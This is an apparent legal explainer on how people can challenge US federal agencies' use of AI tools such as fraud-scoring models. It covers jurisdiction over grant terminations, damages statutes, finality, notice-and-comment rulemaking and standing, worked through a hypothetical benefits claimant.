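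Reinstating a grant has much the same practical effect whichever argument supports it, so the outcome for these researchers depended on the source of the right they claimed. Members of the first class pointed out that they were not parties to the grant agreements, which the agencies had made with the university, and that only a party can normally sue under the Tucker Act. The Ninth Circuit replied that some plaintiffs in the NIH case had not been parties either. The first class may therefore have no court in which to argue that the letters were arbitrary.

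The government asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the justices refused on November 16, 2026, according to the docket in *Trump v. Thakur* (2026). The refusal does not settle the Tucker Act question, because the government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues) presented a question about the First Amendment.

Some APA claims have stayed in district court when the plaintiffs did not ask for payment. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit let states continue their challenge to the Education Department's decisions to discontinue school mental health grants. According to Bloomberg Law's *Education Department Halt on Mental Health Grants Still Blocked* (2025), the states did not claim an automatic right to further funding and only wanted the decisions set aside. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* describes a similar ruling by a federal court in Illinois on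 an OMB directive that ended more than $600 million in public health grants. In that case, striking down the directive would not automatically have restored any grant.

On August 7, 2026, the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled that agencies could not impose mass freezes on grants they had already awarded, but that a court could not order them to pay the money out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Earlier that year, the Fourth Circuit ruled against grantees because the district judge had told the government to restore their access to funds immediately.

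In October the First Circuit heard the government's appeal in Harvard University's case over more than $2 billion in frozen research funding. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reported that the government's lawyers focused on jurisdiction. The judges seemed to doubt that the dispute belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*, but judges' questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how they will rule.

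The D.C. Circuit has struggled most with a case about climate grants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had moved $20 billion into Citibank accounts in the names of eight nonprofits. It canceled the grants under the Trump administration, and five recipients, whose grants totaled $16 billion, sued.

In September 2025 a panel ruled two to one for the EPA. The majority treated the case as a contract dispute, in which the government had allegedly broken its promise to keep funding the nonprofits. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, reasoning that the money was already the nonprofits' property and that they wanted the government to stop interfering with it. The D.C. Circuit (2025) later vacated the panel's judgment so that the full court could hear the case.

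On August 4, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit voted six to four in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank* to uphold the part of the order that stopped the EPA from carrying out its grant terminations. The majority found that the agency had probably violated a statute by canceling the grants solely because it disagreed with Congress's policy. The dissenters relied mainly on Congress's later repeal of that statute. The majority must have believed that the district court had jurisdiction, but the short judgment does not mention the Tucker Act, so lower courts have no reasoning to follow on that question.

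On November 2 the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case, now called *Zeldin v. Climate United Fund*. One of the petition's two questions is which court can hear such a challenge. If the justices take the case, they could give their first ruling on that question after full briefing and argument. They had not responded by December 3, and a separate agreement kept the money frozen (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*).

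### What the humanities ruling did about money

Judge McMahon had to deal with both emergency orders in May 2026, when she ruled on the mass cancellation of humanities grants. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help choose some of the grants to cancel. The government argued that every claim about the cancellations belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

McMahon kept the constitutional and ultra vires claims because the plaintiffs' rights came from the Constitution and from limits on officials' powers rather than from the grant agreements, and because they wanted her to void a decision rather than award money. She also noted that the claims court cannot hear First Amendment or equal protection claims and has no general power to grant injunctions. The government's reading would have left the plaintiffs with no court for those claims, and she held that Congress would have to clearly state that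 result before a judge could accept it.

The government can answer that an order voiding a termination revives a promise to pay, whatever the order's legal basis. Crowell & Moring's account of Barrett's opinion gives this argument some support. According to the firm, she thought the APA's waiver does not extend to enforcing contractual payments, regardless of the substantive basis for the claim. But she was discussing APA claims, and the firm concluded that the NIH order did not affect rulings on other grounds.

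McMahon did not decide the APA claims. One group of plaintiffs had conceded that the emergency orders appeared to bar those claims, while preserving the point for appeal. She could grant the relief the plaintiffs wanted without ruling on the claims, so she chose to wait for a Supreme Court decision on the merits.

Her order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and bars it from moving the money elsewhere because of the unlawful terminations. It does not require "the immediate payment of grant funds" or decide whether anyone has a contractual right to be paid. She had also left any payment order to the claims court in 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

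One plaintiff, the biographer William Goldstein, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant before the cancellation. The ruling voids his termination notice, but if the endowment still withholds the last $10,000, he might need a separate contract claim to collect it. A district court could hear that claim under the Little Tucker Act, which covers claims of up to $10,000.

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), another plaintiff, is appealing in the Second Circuit, which covers New York. According to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, that appeal concerns the endowment's closed offices and programs, not the grant terminations.

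### What Pratt could recover

Suppose Pratt has now gone without ten benefit payments of $1,000 each, and her landlord has evicted her. Moving, storage and a new deposit cost her $4,000. She wants her benefit restored, a new decision that does not rely on the flag, the $10,000 in missed payments, and the $4,000.

| What Pratt wants | Amount | Statute | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit reinstated | $1,000 a month from now on | Social Security Act | District court, after the agency's own appeals |
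| A new decision | None directly | Social Security Act | District court, after the agency's own appeals |
| Back benefits | $10,000 | Social Security Act | District court, after the agency's own appeals |
| Cost of the eviction | $4,000 | Only a separate damages statute, if one applies | Usually district court |

Pratt's $10,000 is not "money damages" under *Bowen*, because a statute entitled her to each payment. Her claim is not a contract claim either, because a worker's right to Social Security does not rest on a contract, as the Supreme Court explained in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). She therefore avoids the problem that has defeated many grantees. She would still normally sue under the Social Security Act rather than the APA, because Congress gave benefit claims their own route to court.

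A judge who finds the agency's decision faulty might send the case back for a new decision instead of ordering payment. The agency could then stop her benefit again for better reasons, and she would not receive the $10,000. If she does recover benefits, she probably would not receive interest for the delay, because interest against the government generally requires a separate waiver of sovereign immunity.

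If she received some other federal payment that had no special review statute, the amount she claimed could affect her choice of court. If the statute behind that payment required the government to pay, she could sue for ten missed payments in district court under the Little Tucker Act. Eleven would exceed the Act's $10,000 limit, and she would have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims unless she gave up the excess.

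The $4,000 is clearly damages, because Pratt had no right to it before the agency stopped her benefit, and it would compensate her for a consequence of that decision. She could win on everything else and still have to bear that cost herself.

### Separate routes to damages

**The Federal Tort Claims Act** makes the United States liable for an employee's negligent or wrongful act when a private person would be liable under the law of the state where it happened. Before suing, the injured person must send the agency a written claim for a specific sum within two years. They can sue if the agency denies the claim or does not decide it within six months.

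The Act excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, even if an official abused his discretion. An agency would probably invoke this exclusion to defend its choice of a model or of the score that triggers a flag. That defense would be weaker if an employee had skipped a check that the agency's rules required. The Social Security Act is a further obstacle for Pratt because it bars tort suits against the government to recover on claims that arise under its benefit provisions. Courts have relied on that bar to dismiss suits over the consequences of stopped benefits.

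The Act is more promising for the man whom federal agents held overnight because of a mistaken face match, since it allows claims for false imprisonment by federal law enforcement officers. But in *Martin v. United States* (2025), which concerned an FBI raid on the wrong house, the Supreme Court held that the exclusion for policy judgments still applies to such claims.

**A *Bivens* claim** seeks damages from an individual officer for violating the Constitution. The name comes from a 1971 case about an unlawful search and arrest, and the Supreme Court has not extended the claim to a new setting since 1980. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border alleged that a Border Patrol agent used excessive force against him and retaliated when he complained. The Court refused to allow either claim. Judges must now reject a new kind of *Bivens* claim if there is any reason to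 think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow damages. An agency's own grievance process can be reason enough.

Pratt's prospects were poor even before *Egbert*. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the Court refused damages to people whose disability benefits the government had wrongly stopped. It accepted that restoring the benefits would not fully compensate them for the hardship, but left that problem to Congress.

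**The Privacy Act** allows damages when an agency fails to keep a person's records accurate enough to treat her fairly and then makes a decision against her as a result. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. The plaintiff must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully, not just carelessly. She must also prove a financial loss, because the Supreme Court ruled in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that the Act does not cover emotional distress.

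Pratt's $4,000 is a financial loss, so a Privacy Act claim may be her best way to recover it. She would need evidence that the agency knew the matched records were unreliable, or recklessly ignored signs that they were. The agency could argue that its model's flag is an opinion and so can't be inaccurate the way a fact can. It could also argue that she is using the Privacy Act to reargue her benefits case.

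**The Fair Credit Reporting Act** governs the information that lenders and others send to credit bureaus. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), a man said the agency kept reporting his federal housing loan as overdue after he had repaid it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he could sue for damages, because the Act applies to any "person" and defines that word to include government agencies.

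The Act could help Pratt if Social Security decided it had overpaid her and reported the debt to a credit bureau. A flag from a fraud model would not be enough on its own. She would first have to dispute the reported debt with the bureau, which would notify the agency. If the agency then failed to investigate properly, she could sue for the harm the failure caused.

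## Whether using an AI tool counts as reviewable agency action

Even a plaintiff who wants no money must identify a particular act for the judge to review under the APA. Pratt could challenge the agency's purchase of a fraud model, its policy of using the model, the score that flagged her file, or the letter that stopped her benefit. Courts are much more willing to review the letter, but her lawyer would rather start with the purchase or the policy, because an order against either might protect everyone whose records the model compares.

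### What the APA's definitions cover

The U.S. Code defines an "order" as a final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking. A "sanction" includes withholding "relief", which includes money and assistance. The letter to Pratt fits the definitions of both an order and a sanction. A "rule" is an agency statement with "future effect" that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy, or describes the agency's procedures. An instruction telling staff to stop payment on every flagged file could be a rule.

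The purchase and the score are harder to fit within the definition of agency action. The purchase contract requires a vendor to supply software but does not decide any beneficiary's case. The score does not settle Pratt's case until an employee acts on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have sometimes refused to review negotiating positions, publications and press releases because they were not rules, orders or sanctions, and the government would argue that a score is no different. But the definition also covers the "equivalent" of an order or sanction, so Pratt has an argument if the score decides the outcome in practice.

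### Challenges to a whole program

Pratt cannot sue over "the agency's use of AI" in general. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), an environmental group challenged what it called the government's "land withdrawal review program", which consisted of about 1,250 separate decisions to lift restrictions on public land. The Supreme Court held that the program was not an agency action because the name only described an agency's continuing work. People who want a program improved as a whole must ask the agency or Congress.

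The Court still allows a person to challenge a specific order or regulation that harms them if the agency applies it across the board, and a win may change the entire program. Pratt would therefore want to find the directive governing how staff treat flagged files.

Complaints about inaction face a similar limit. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups said the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. A statute required the bureau to preserve the land but left the method to its judgment. The Court held that a judge can compel an agency to act only if the law requires it to take a discrete action. Under this test, a court probably would not order an agency to "monitor its models properly," but it might order one to issue a report that a statute requires by a fixed date.

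### Why a risk score usually fails the finality test

The test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the agency that ran an irrigation project to keep minimum water levels in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued because they wanted the water. The Supreme Court held that an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences.

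The advice met both conditions. The irrigation agency could technically ignore it, but its staff would then risk civil and criminal penalties if they harmed the fish. Following it protected them from those penalties.

A typical risk score has no such effect. It is one step toward a decision, and nothing happens to the person until an official acts. McGarity and Wagner's *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* surveyed three decades of lawsuits over Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) models and found that courts had not traditionally reviewed models the agency used internally, for example to set priorities.

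Even a published model result may not be final agency action. Tobacco companies and growers challenged an EPA assessment of the health risks of secondhand smoke. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the agency had finished its work, but held that the assessment was not final because it did not itself restrict smoking. If other governments relied on it to impose restrictions, the court considered those their own independent decisions. An agency defending a fraud score would similarly argue that the employee who reviewed it made an independent decision.

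Under 5 U.S.C. § 704, a court that reviews a final agency action can also review the preliminary steps that led to it, so Pratt can still challenge the flag as part of a case about the letter. The finality requirement mainly hurts people who want a flag removed before an agency uses it against them.

### When officials always follow the score

A score is more likely to be final if officials have no real choice about following it. The clearest case would be a regulation that stops payment automatically above a certain score. An internal instruction that forbids employees to override the model would also help the plaintiff.

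The D.C. Circuit has considered how agencies use a document as well as how they label it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), it reviewed EPA guidance on monitoring air pollution even though EPA had labeled the guidance nonbinding and not final. The agency's field offices treated the guidance as controlling, and state regulators had to follow it when they issued permits. If supervisors treat a fraud score the same way, a challenger could argue that the policy of following it is final.

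A high rate of agreement between employees and the model would not by itself prove that the model in effect makes the decisions. If employees stop payment in 9,900 of every 10,000 flagged cases, the agency could say that the model is accurate and that its employees reached the same conclusion independently. Pratt would have a stronger argument if employees had two minutes for each file, could not see the underlying records, or needed a supervisor's permission to disagree.

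In the humanities grants case, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and officials adopted its output. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the government said the exchanges merely provided "context", but Judge McMahon treated the classifications as the government's own. That holding concerned responsibility for discrimination, and the plaintiffs were challenging completed terminations, so it does not establish that a chatbot's answer would have been reviewable before anyone canceled a grant.

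Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* cites the D.C. Circuit's principle that responsibility for a policy decision stays with the agency "rather than the computer". This principle can help plaintiffs on responsibility, because it prevents an agency from blaming its software. But it can help the government on finality, because it supports the view that the reviewable act is the official's decision, not the tool's output.

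Some database entries have consequences of their own. In 2025 several district judges treated Immigration and Customs Enforcement's termination of foreign students' records as probably final agency action, although the government described the database as an internal tool.

### When adopting a system is final

An agency's policy of using a model falls between a model's score and a decision about one person. Two recent rulings from the same federal court in Washington, both about access to government data rather than AI models, suggest what may matter in deciding whether a court can review such a policy.

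In *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), a retirees' group and two unions challenged the Treasury Department's decision to give DOGE staff access to payment records. They alleged that Treasury was sharing the records outside the department. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that a policy of doing so would likely be final agency action, because an agency cannot take data back once shared, and the Privacy Act limits when it may share records.

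But the evidence showed that everyone with authorized access was a Treasury employee. One person had emailed records to two people at another agency, but this was unauthorized and not part of a pattern. The judge held that the internal access was not final. She worried that ruling otherwise would invite lawsuits over a vast range of everyday operational choices. The plaintiffs' ultra vires claim also failed, partly because privacy and tax statutes offered other remedies.

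Three months later, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the plaintiffs. Homeland Security had expanded SAVE, its system for checking citizenship and immigration status, to draw on Social Security records, cover citizens born in the United States, and let users such as state election offices search for many people at once. The plaintiffs, including the privacy group EPIC (2026), argued that the overhaul was final agency action.

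Sooknanan set aside the department's October 2025 public notice of the modified system. She found that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the APA, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). The government could still appeal when NPR reported the decision.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Treasury had given its own employees access to its own records, while Homeland Security had combined records from two agencies and opened them to outside users. By this reasoning, Pratt would find it harder to challenge a model that Social Security uses only to sort its own files than one whose flags Social Security sends to another agency.

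The stage of a case also matters. In December 2025 a New York judge refused to dismiss a suit over DOGE's access to federal personnel records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025). The Treasury plaintiffs also survived the early stage of their case, but lost after the evidence contradicted their account of who could see the data.

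Even a final policy may not be ripe, meaning ready for a court to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, a rule is more likely to be ripe if people must change their conduct immediately or risk serious penalties. People scored by a fraud model usually don't have to do anything in response, so a judge might tell them to wait until the agency uses the model against them.

An agency's purchase of a model remains the weakest target for a lawsuit. The agency may never use the software, and any harm to a beneficiary would come only after a separate decision to deploy it.

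### Whether a model is a rule that needs public comment

Under section 553 of the APA, an agency generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before adopting the rule. Challengers can argue that a model applied to every beneficiary works like a written rule, and that an agency should not be able to avoid notice and comment by putting its criteria into software. If the agency instead proposed a regulation that treated claims with two addresses and a recent bank transfer as suspicious, the public could comment on those criteria.

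The best precedent for plaintiffs is *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988). A steel company asked the EPA to take its waste off a list of hazardous wastes. The agency refused after using a model to predict how much contamination would reach groundwater. It called the model a policy statement, which would not need public comment. The D.C. Circuit rejected that description because the agency had shown "almost no readiness to re-examine" the model's basic assumptions, as McGarity and Wagner recount. The court held that the model was a rule requiring notice and comment, according to the digest in ELR's *McLouth Steel Prods. Corp. v. Thomas* (1988).

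The same court applied similar reasoning to airport body scanners in 2011, when EPIC challenged their use. The Transportation Security Administration argued that its decision to screen passengers with them was procedural, interpretive or a statement of policy. The judges rejected all three descriptions because the scanners intruded on privacy much more than metal detectors did and passengers had to comply. The court ordered the agency to seek public comment but let it keep using the scanners in the meantime.

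An agency defending a fraud model would have several exemptions to choose from.

| Exemption from notice and comment | The agency's argument | The challenger's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive rules | The model only applies what the statute already means | The statute does not contain the model's weights or its cutoff |
| General statements of policy | Employees remain free to disagree with the flag | In practice they must follow it |
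| Rules of agency procedure | The model only chooses which files to examine | It changes who keeps a benefit |
| Benefits, grants, loans and contracts | The model concerns benefits | Another statute or the agency's own regulations may require comment anyway |
| Good cause | Delay would let fraud continue | The agency had time to seek comment while it built the model |

The benefits exemption could defeat a challenge to some other programs, but it is less useful against Pratt because the Social Security Act subjects the commissioner's regulations to section 553's procedures. Congress has also removed the exemption for veterans' benefits, and Veterans Affairs reports more high-impact AI uses than any other agency.

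The procedural exemption is probably the government's best argument for a model that only selects files. In *Kast Metals* (1984), the workplace safety agency had used a plan based on injury statistics to choose which employers to inspect. The Fifth Circuit held that the plan was procedural because it determined where inspectors looked without changing the safety rules that employers had to follow.

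But in 1999 the D.C. Circuit struck down a different inspection plan, under which employers could greatly reduce their chance of an inspection by adopting a safety program stricter than the law required. The agency should have asked for comments because the plan pressured employers to change their conduct. A model that sends Pratt's file to an employee for a fresh review resembles the first plan, while one that effectively determines what evidence she needs to keep her benefit is closer to a substantive rule.

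Agencies also worry that publishing a fraud model would teach people how to evade it, but they need not publish every detail. McGarity and Wagner point to a 1994 case in which the D.C. Circuit approved of how the EPA had presented an air pollution model. The EPA had explained the model's basis, justified its assumptions, invited comments on them, answered the significant comments and revised some parameters. Social Security might disclose its model's data sources, assumptions and error rates while keeping the exact weights secret. Whether the public could then comment usefully would depend on how much the agency withheld.

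Pratt has a related argument if the agency kept the policy secret. The U.S. Code requires agencies to publish their substantive rules and general policies in the Federal Register. An agency may not use an unpublished rule or policy against a person who did not have actual and timely notice of it.

### Whether retraining creates a new rule

The APA defines rulemaking to include amending a rule, so seeking public comment on a substantive rule does not allow an agency to change it later without further comment. But not every change to a model amends a rule. McGarity and Wagner note that the D.C. Circuit has let the EPA make minor technical changes to model-based emissions budgets without a new round of comments.

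Whether updating an AI tool counts as reviewable agency action should depend on what the agency adopted and what the update changes. If a published rule states which factors count and sets a maximum rate of false flags, retraining the model on newer records within those limits looks like applying the rule. If the update adds credit records or doubles the number of people the model flags, the agency has a weaker case for calling the change technical.

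Models that learn continuously are harder cases because many small updates can add up to a different policy, even if no single update looks significant. Caputo proposes a test for when a change to a model should require new process, but courts have not yet settled on one.

### Choices that the law leaves to the agency

The APA also excludes from judicial review action "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts apply this exclusion narrowly, to cases where a statute gives them no meaningful standard for judging the agency's choice.

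In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case on enforcement, prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use in lethal injections of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because an agency must weigh its resources, priorities and chances of success. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow.

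In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Court applied similar reasoning to spending. The Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children that it had funded from a lump sum, and no statute required it to spend the money on that program. The Court held that the APA did not allow courts to review that choice. An agency could cite this case to defend buying an AI tool with money from its general budget, unless Congress had restricted the use of that money.

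*Webster v. Doe* (1988) limits the exclusion. The Central Intelligence Agency dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. A statute let its director dismiss anyone whenever he considered it advisable "in the interests of the United States". The Court held that this language left courts no standard for judging an APA claim that the dismissal was unreasonable. But the employee could still argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims.

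Suppose an agency uses a model to rank beneficiaries for fraud investigations. *Chaney* is an obstacle for a person who objects that the model ranked someone else too low to be investigated. A person whom the model selects can argue that *Chaney* concerned a refusal to act, not the use of government power against someone. She still faces the finality rule, because opening an investigation normally decides nothing about her rights. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that even a formal complaint against a company was not final, despite the cost of defending against it.

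She can challenge any penalty that results from the investigation. She could also object to how the agency selected her if a statute set criteria for choosing cases. McGarity and Wagner cite a decision allowing review of the EPA's priority list of hazardous waste sites because the statute set clear criteria for listing a site. Without such criteria, she would do better with a constitutional claim, for example that the model selected people because of their race. She could use *Webster* to get that claim past the discretion exclusion, but she would still have to prove it.

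### Whether people can enforce the government's AI rules

If Social Security never wrote the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, Pratt's lawyer might rely on the *Accardi* principle that an agency must follow its own rules. The principle comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend his deportation, and regulations required the board to use its own judgment. He alleged that it had instead followed a list of "unsavory characters" that the Attorney General wanted to deport. The Supreme Court held that he should have a chance to prove it.

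The facts of Accardi are useful to anyone who claims that an official merely followed a model's output. If a binding regulation requires an employee to exercise independent judgment and she simply accepts the model's flag, the flag is closely comparable to the list in Accardi.

M-25-21 is a weaker foundation because it is a memorandum to agencies, not a regulation. Executive branch documents also commonly disclaim enforceable rights. The usual wording, as in a 2021 executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code, is that the order "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" enforceable against the government. The January 2025 executive order on AI that led to M-25-21 has the same clause.

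Challengers can answer that they do not need the memorandum to create a right to sue, since the APA already lets them challenge an unlawful final action. They can also point out that courts sometimes disregard standard disclaimers, as the D.C. Circuit did with the EPA guidance on air pollution. But the companies in that case were resisting guidance that the agency treated as binding on them, while Pratt would be trying to turn guidance into a duty that the agency owes to her.

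Supreme Court decisions also support the government. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Court said that Social Security's internal claims manual had no legal force and did not bind the agency. In the case about off-road vehicles, the Court refused to enforce a land-use plan's statement that the bureau would monitor an area, because the plan did not create a binding commitment. The government may raise the same objection if someone sues to enforce an agency's published plan for complying with M-25-21.

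Courts have enforced some internal procedures that protect individuals, as in *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), and Pratt could argue that human review and appeal requirements exist for people like her. That would be harder to argue if the agency's policy let an official waive those requirements, as the new Homeland Security directive does. A suit based on M-25-21 alone would therefore probably fail. She would have a better claim if the missing safeguard also appeared in a statute or regulation. Otherwise, she could use the breach as evidence that the agency had decided her case carelessly.

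### How long a plaintiff has to sue

A plaintiff has six years to bring an APA claim unless another statute sets a different deadline. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this period starts when an agency's rule injures the plaintiff. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The government argued that the deadline had passed in 2017, six years after the agency issued the rule, but the Court's ruling allowed the truck stop to sue.

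The decision helps people who are first harmed by a model long after an agency adopts it. If an agency adopted a model in 2018 and used it to stop someone's benefit in 2026, that person could argue that they have until 2032 to challenge the policy. Someone who lost a benefit because of the model in 2019 would ordinarily have had only until 2025. The agency might argue that the 2026 claimant's injury began earlier, when the model first scored them, but it is doubtful that a score with no effect would count as an injury.

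Under the Social Security Act, which would normally govern her suit, Pratt generally has 60 days to sue after receiving notice of the agency's final decision, so she should not count on having six years.

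## Standing and finding out that a model was used

A plaintiff who challenges a final agency action in time still needs standing. She must show that she has suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. She must show this separately for each claim and each kind of relief.

Pratt's claim for her missing payments easily meets the test. She has lost $1,000 a month, the agency stopped the money, and a judge can order a new decision. Her request that the agency stop using the model is harder to justify, because an injunction protects her only against future harm. If the mistaken record is still in the database and the agency compares records every month, she can argue that the model will probably flag her again. If the agency has corrected the record, its lawyers will argue that she now faces no more risk than any other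 beneficiary.

### A flag that nobody has acted on

In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report marked him as a possible match to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau that produced the report, had checked only his first and last names against the list. Ramirez sued for damages on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts.

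In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the class had 8,185 members whose credit files contained misleading alerts. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of them had standing, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It had kept the alerts on the other 6,332 in its own files, and the majority compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The dissenters replied that TransUnion had sent out about a quarter of the reports in just seven months, so the risk to everyone else was real.

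The decision is a serious obstacle for a person whom a fraud model has flagged but whose benefit continues. It also makes it less useful for her to show that employees shared the flag within the agency, because the majority did not count TransUnion's internal handling of the alerts as publication. She would have a better argument if the agency had sent the flag to a bank or the police.

The plaintiffs in *TransUnion* wanted damages, but the majority accepted that someone who faces a serious and imminent risk of harm can seek an order to prevent it, which is what APA plaintiffs usually want. If employees review every flag within 60 days and nearly always stop payment, a flagged beneficiary can show such a risk. If the agency scores two million people and acts against 500, the average risk is one in 4,000, and a judge would probably tell a person who was scored to wait.

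### Access to personal records

People can also be injured when the wrong person looks at their records. Courts have long allowed suits against someone who pries into another person's private affairs, even if the intruder tells nobody. Plaintiffs relied on that tradition in 2025 to challenge DOGE's access to federal databases.

Ellen Hollander, a federal district judge in Maryland, accepted the comparison in a case about Social Security records and restricted DOGE's access. In a parallel case about other agencies, a judge on the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, doubted the comparison because he thought letting a few more government employees into a database differed in kind from snooping by reporters or private detectives. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use the Social Security records while the appeal continued, but did not rule on standing.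 The full Fourth Circuit decided that appeal in 2026 (172 F.4th 361). Its opinion, rather than the earlier views of individual judges, is the starting point for similar cases in that circuit.

A federal judge in New York has ruled that the Office of Personnel Management unlawfully gave DOGE staff "broad" access to the records of millions of current and former federal workers, according to Law360's *OPM's DOGE Data Access Was Unlawful, Judge Says*. A judge needs jurisdiction to rule on whether an agency broke the law, so the plaintiffs must have had standing.

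Plaintiffs with standing must also show irreparable harm to get emergency relief. Another New York judge refused to stop the Department of Health and Human Services from sharing aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reported that the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced such harm.

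### Fear of surveillance

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged an Army program that gathered information about civilian protests. They said knowing about the program discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four, holding that a plaintiff cannot sue just because the government is collecting information and might misuse it. The plaintiff must show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

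The Court was equally strict in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that expanded surveillance of foreigners abroad. They believed the government would intercept their calls to clients and sources, so some had paid to travel to meet them in person. Five justices held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could only guess that the government would collect their calls. The travel costs didn't give them standing either, because people cannot create it by spending money to avoid a speculative harm. In some later cases, the Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of injury, which is slightly easier to show.

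A few months after *Clapper*, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a secret court order that required a Verizon company to give the agency records of all its customers' calls. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer, sued. The government argued that the ACLU could not show that anyone had looked at its records. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that the ACLU had standing because the government had collected its records and the NSA's computers searched all of them whenever an analyst ran a query, whether or not a person read the results.

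That reasoning helps people who can prove that an AI system scanned their private records. It helps less when the system reads public posts, because the government can argue that anyone was free to read them.

### Organizations that spend money in response

A group can sue over harm to itself or on behalf of its members. To sue for its members, it must show that at least one of them would have standing, that the lawsuit relates to the group's purpose, and that the case does not require individual members to take part.

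*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) made it harder for organizations to sue over harm to themselves. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had spent time and money on studies, petitions and public education in response. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy.

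The Court distinguished a 1982 case in which a housing group accused a landlord of falsely telling Black renters that no apartments were available. The lies had directly interfered with the group's work helping people find homes. An advocacy group that publishes a guide to Social Security's fraud model resembles the medical associations. A legal aid office would have a stronger claim if the agency's use of the model stopped the office from representing existing clients.

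The ruling has also affected cases already under way. In *Order Reconsidering Standing on Remand* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to reconsider whether legal services groups could challenge an asylum rule, partly because the Supreme Court had decided *Alliance* while the case was on appeal.

### When a person signs off on the output

The government may argue that an employee's judgment, not the model, caused the plaintiff's injury. That argument doesn't matter if Pratt challenges the letter that stopped her benefit, because the employee works for Social Security and the model belongs to it, so the agency caused her loss either way. But if she asks the judge to stop the agency from using the model, she has to connect her loss to the model.

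*Bennett v. Spear*, the endangered fish case, helps her do this. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the irrigation agency's own decision broke the chain of causation between the advice and the ranchers' injury, because the advice had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that decision. Pratt could argue that the flag has the same effect if employees almost always follow it or need permission to reject it.

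The government would cite *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had begun doing so before much of the alleged pressure. The users also had not tied particular removals to particular officials. An agency could likewise say that its employee read Pratt's whole file and found independent reasons to stop her benefit.

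Pratt could answer that the employee opened her file only because the model flagged it. That might persuade a judge that the model contributed to her loss. But if the other evidence in the file justified stopping the benefit, the agency could reply that she would have lost the money in any full review.

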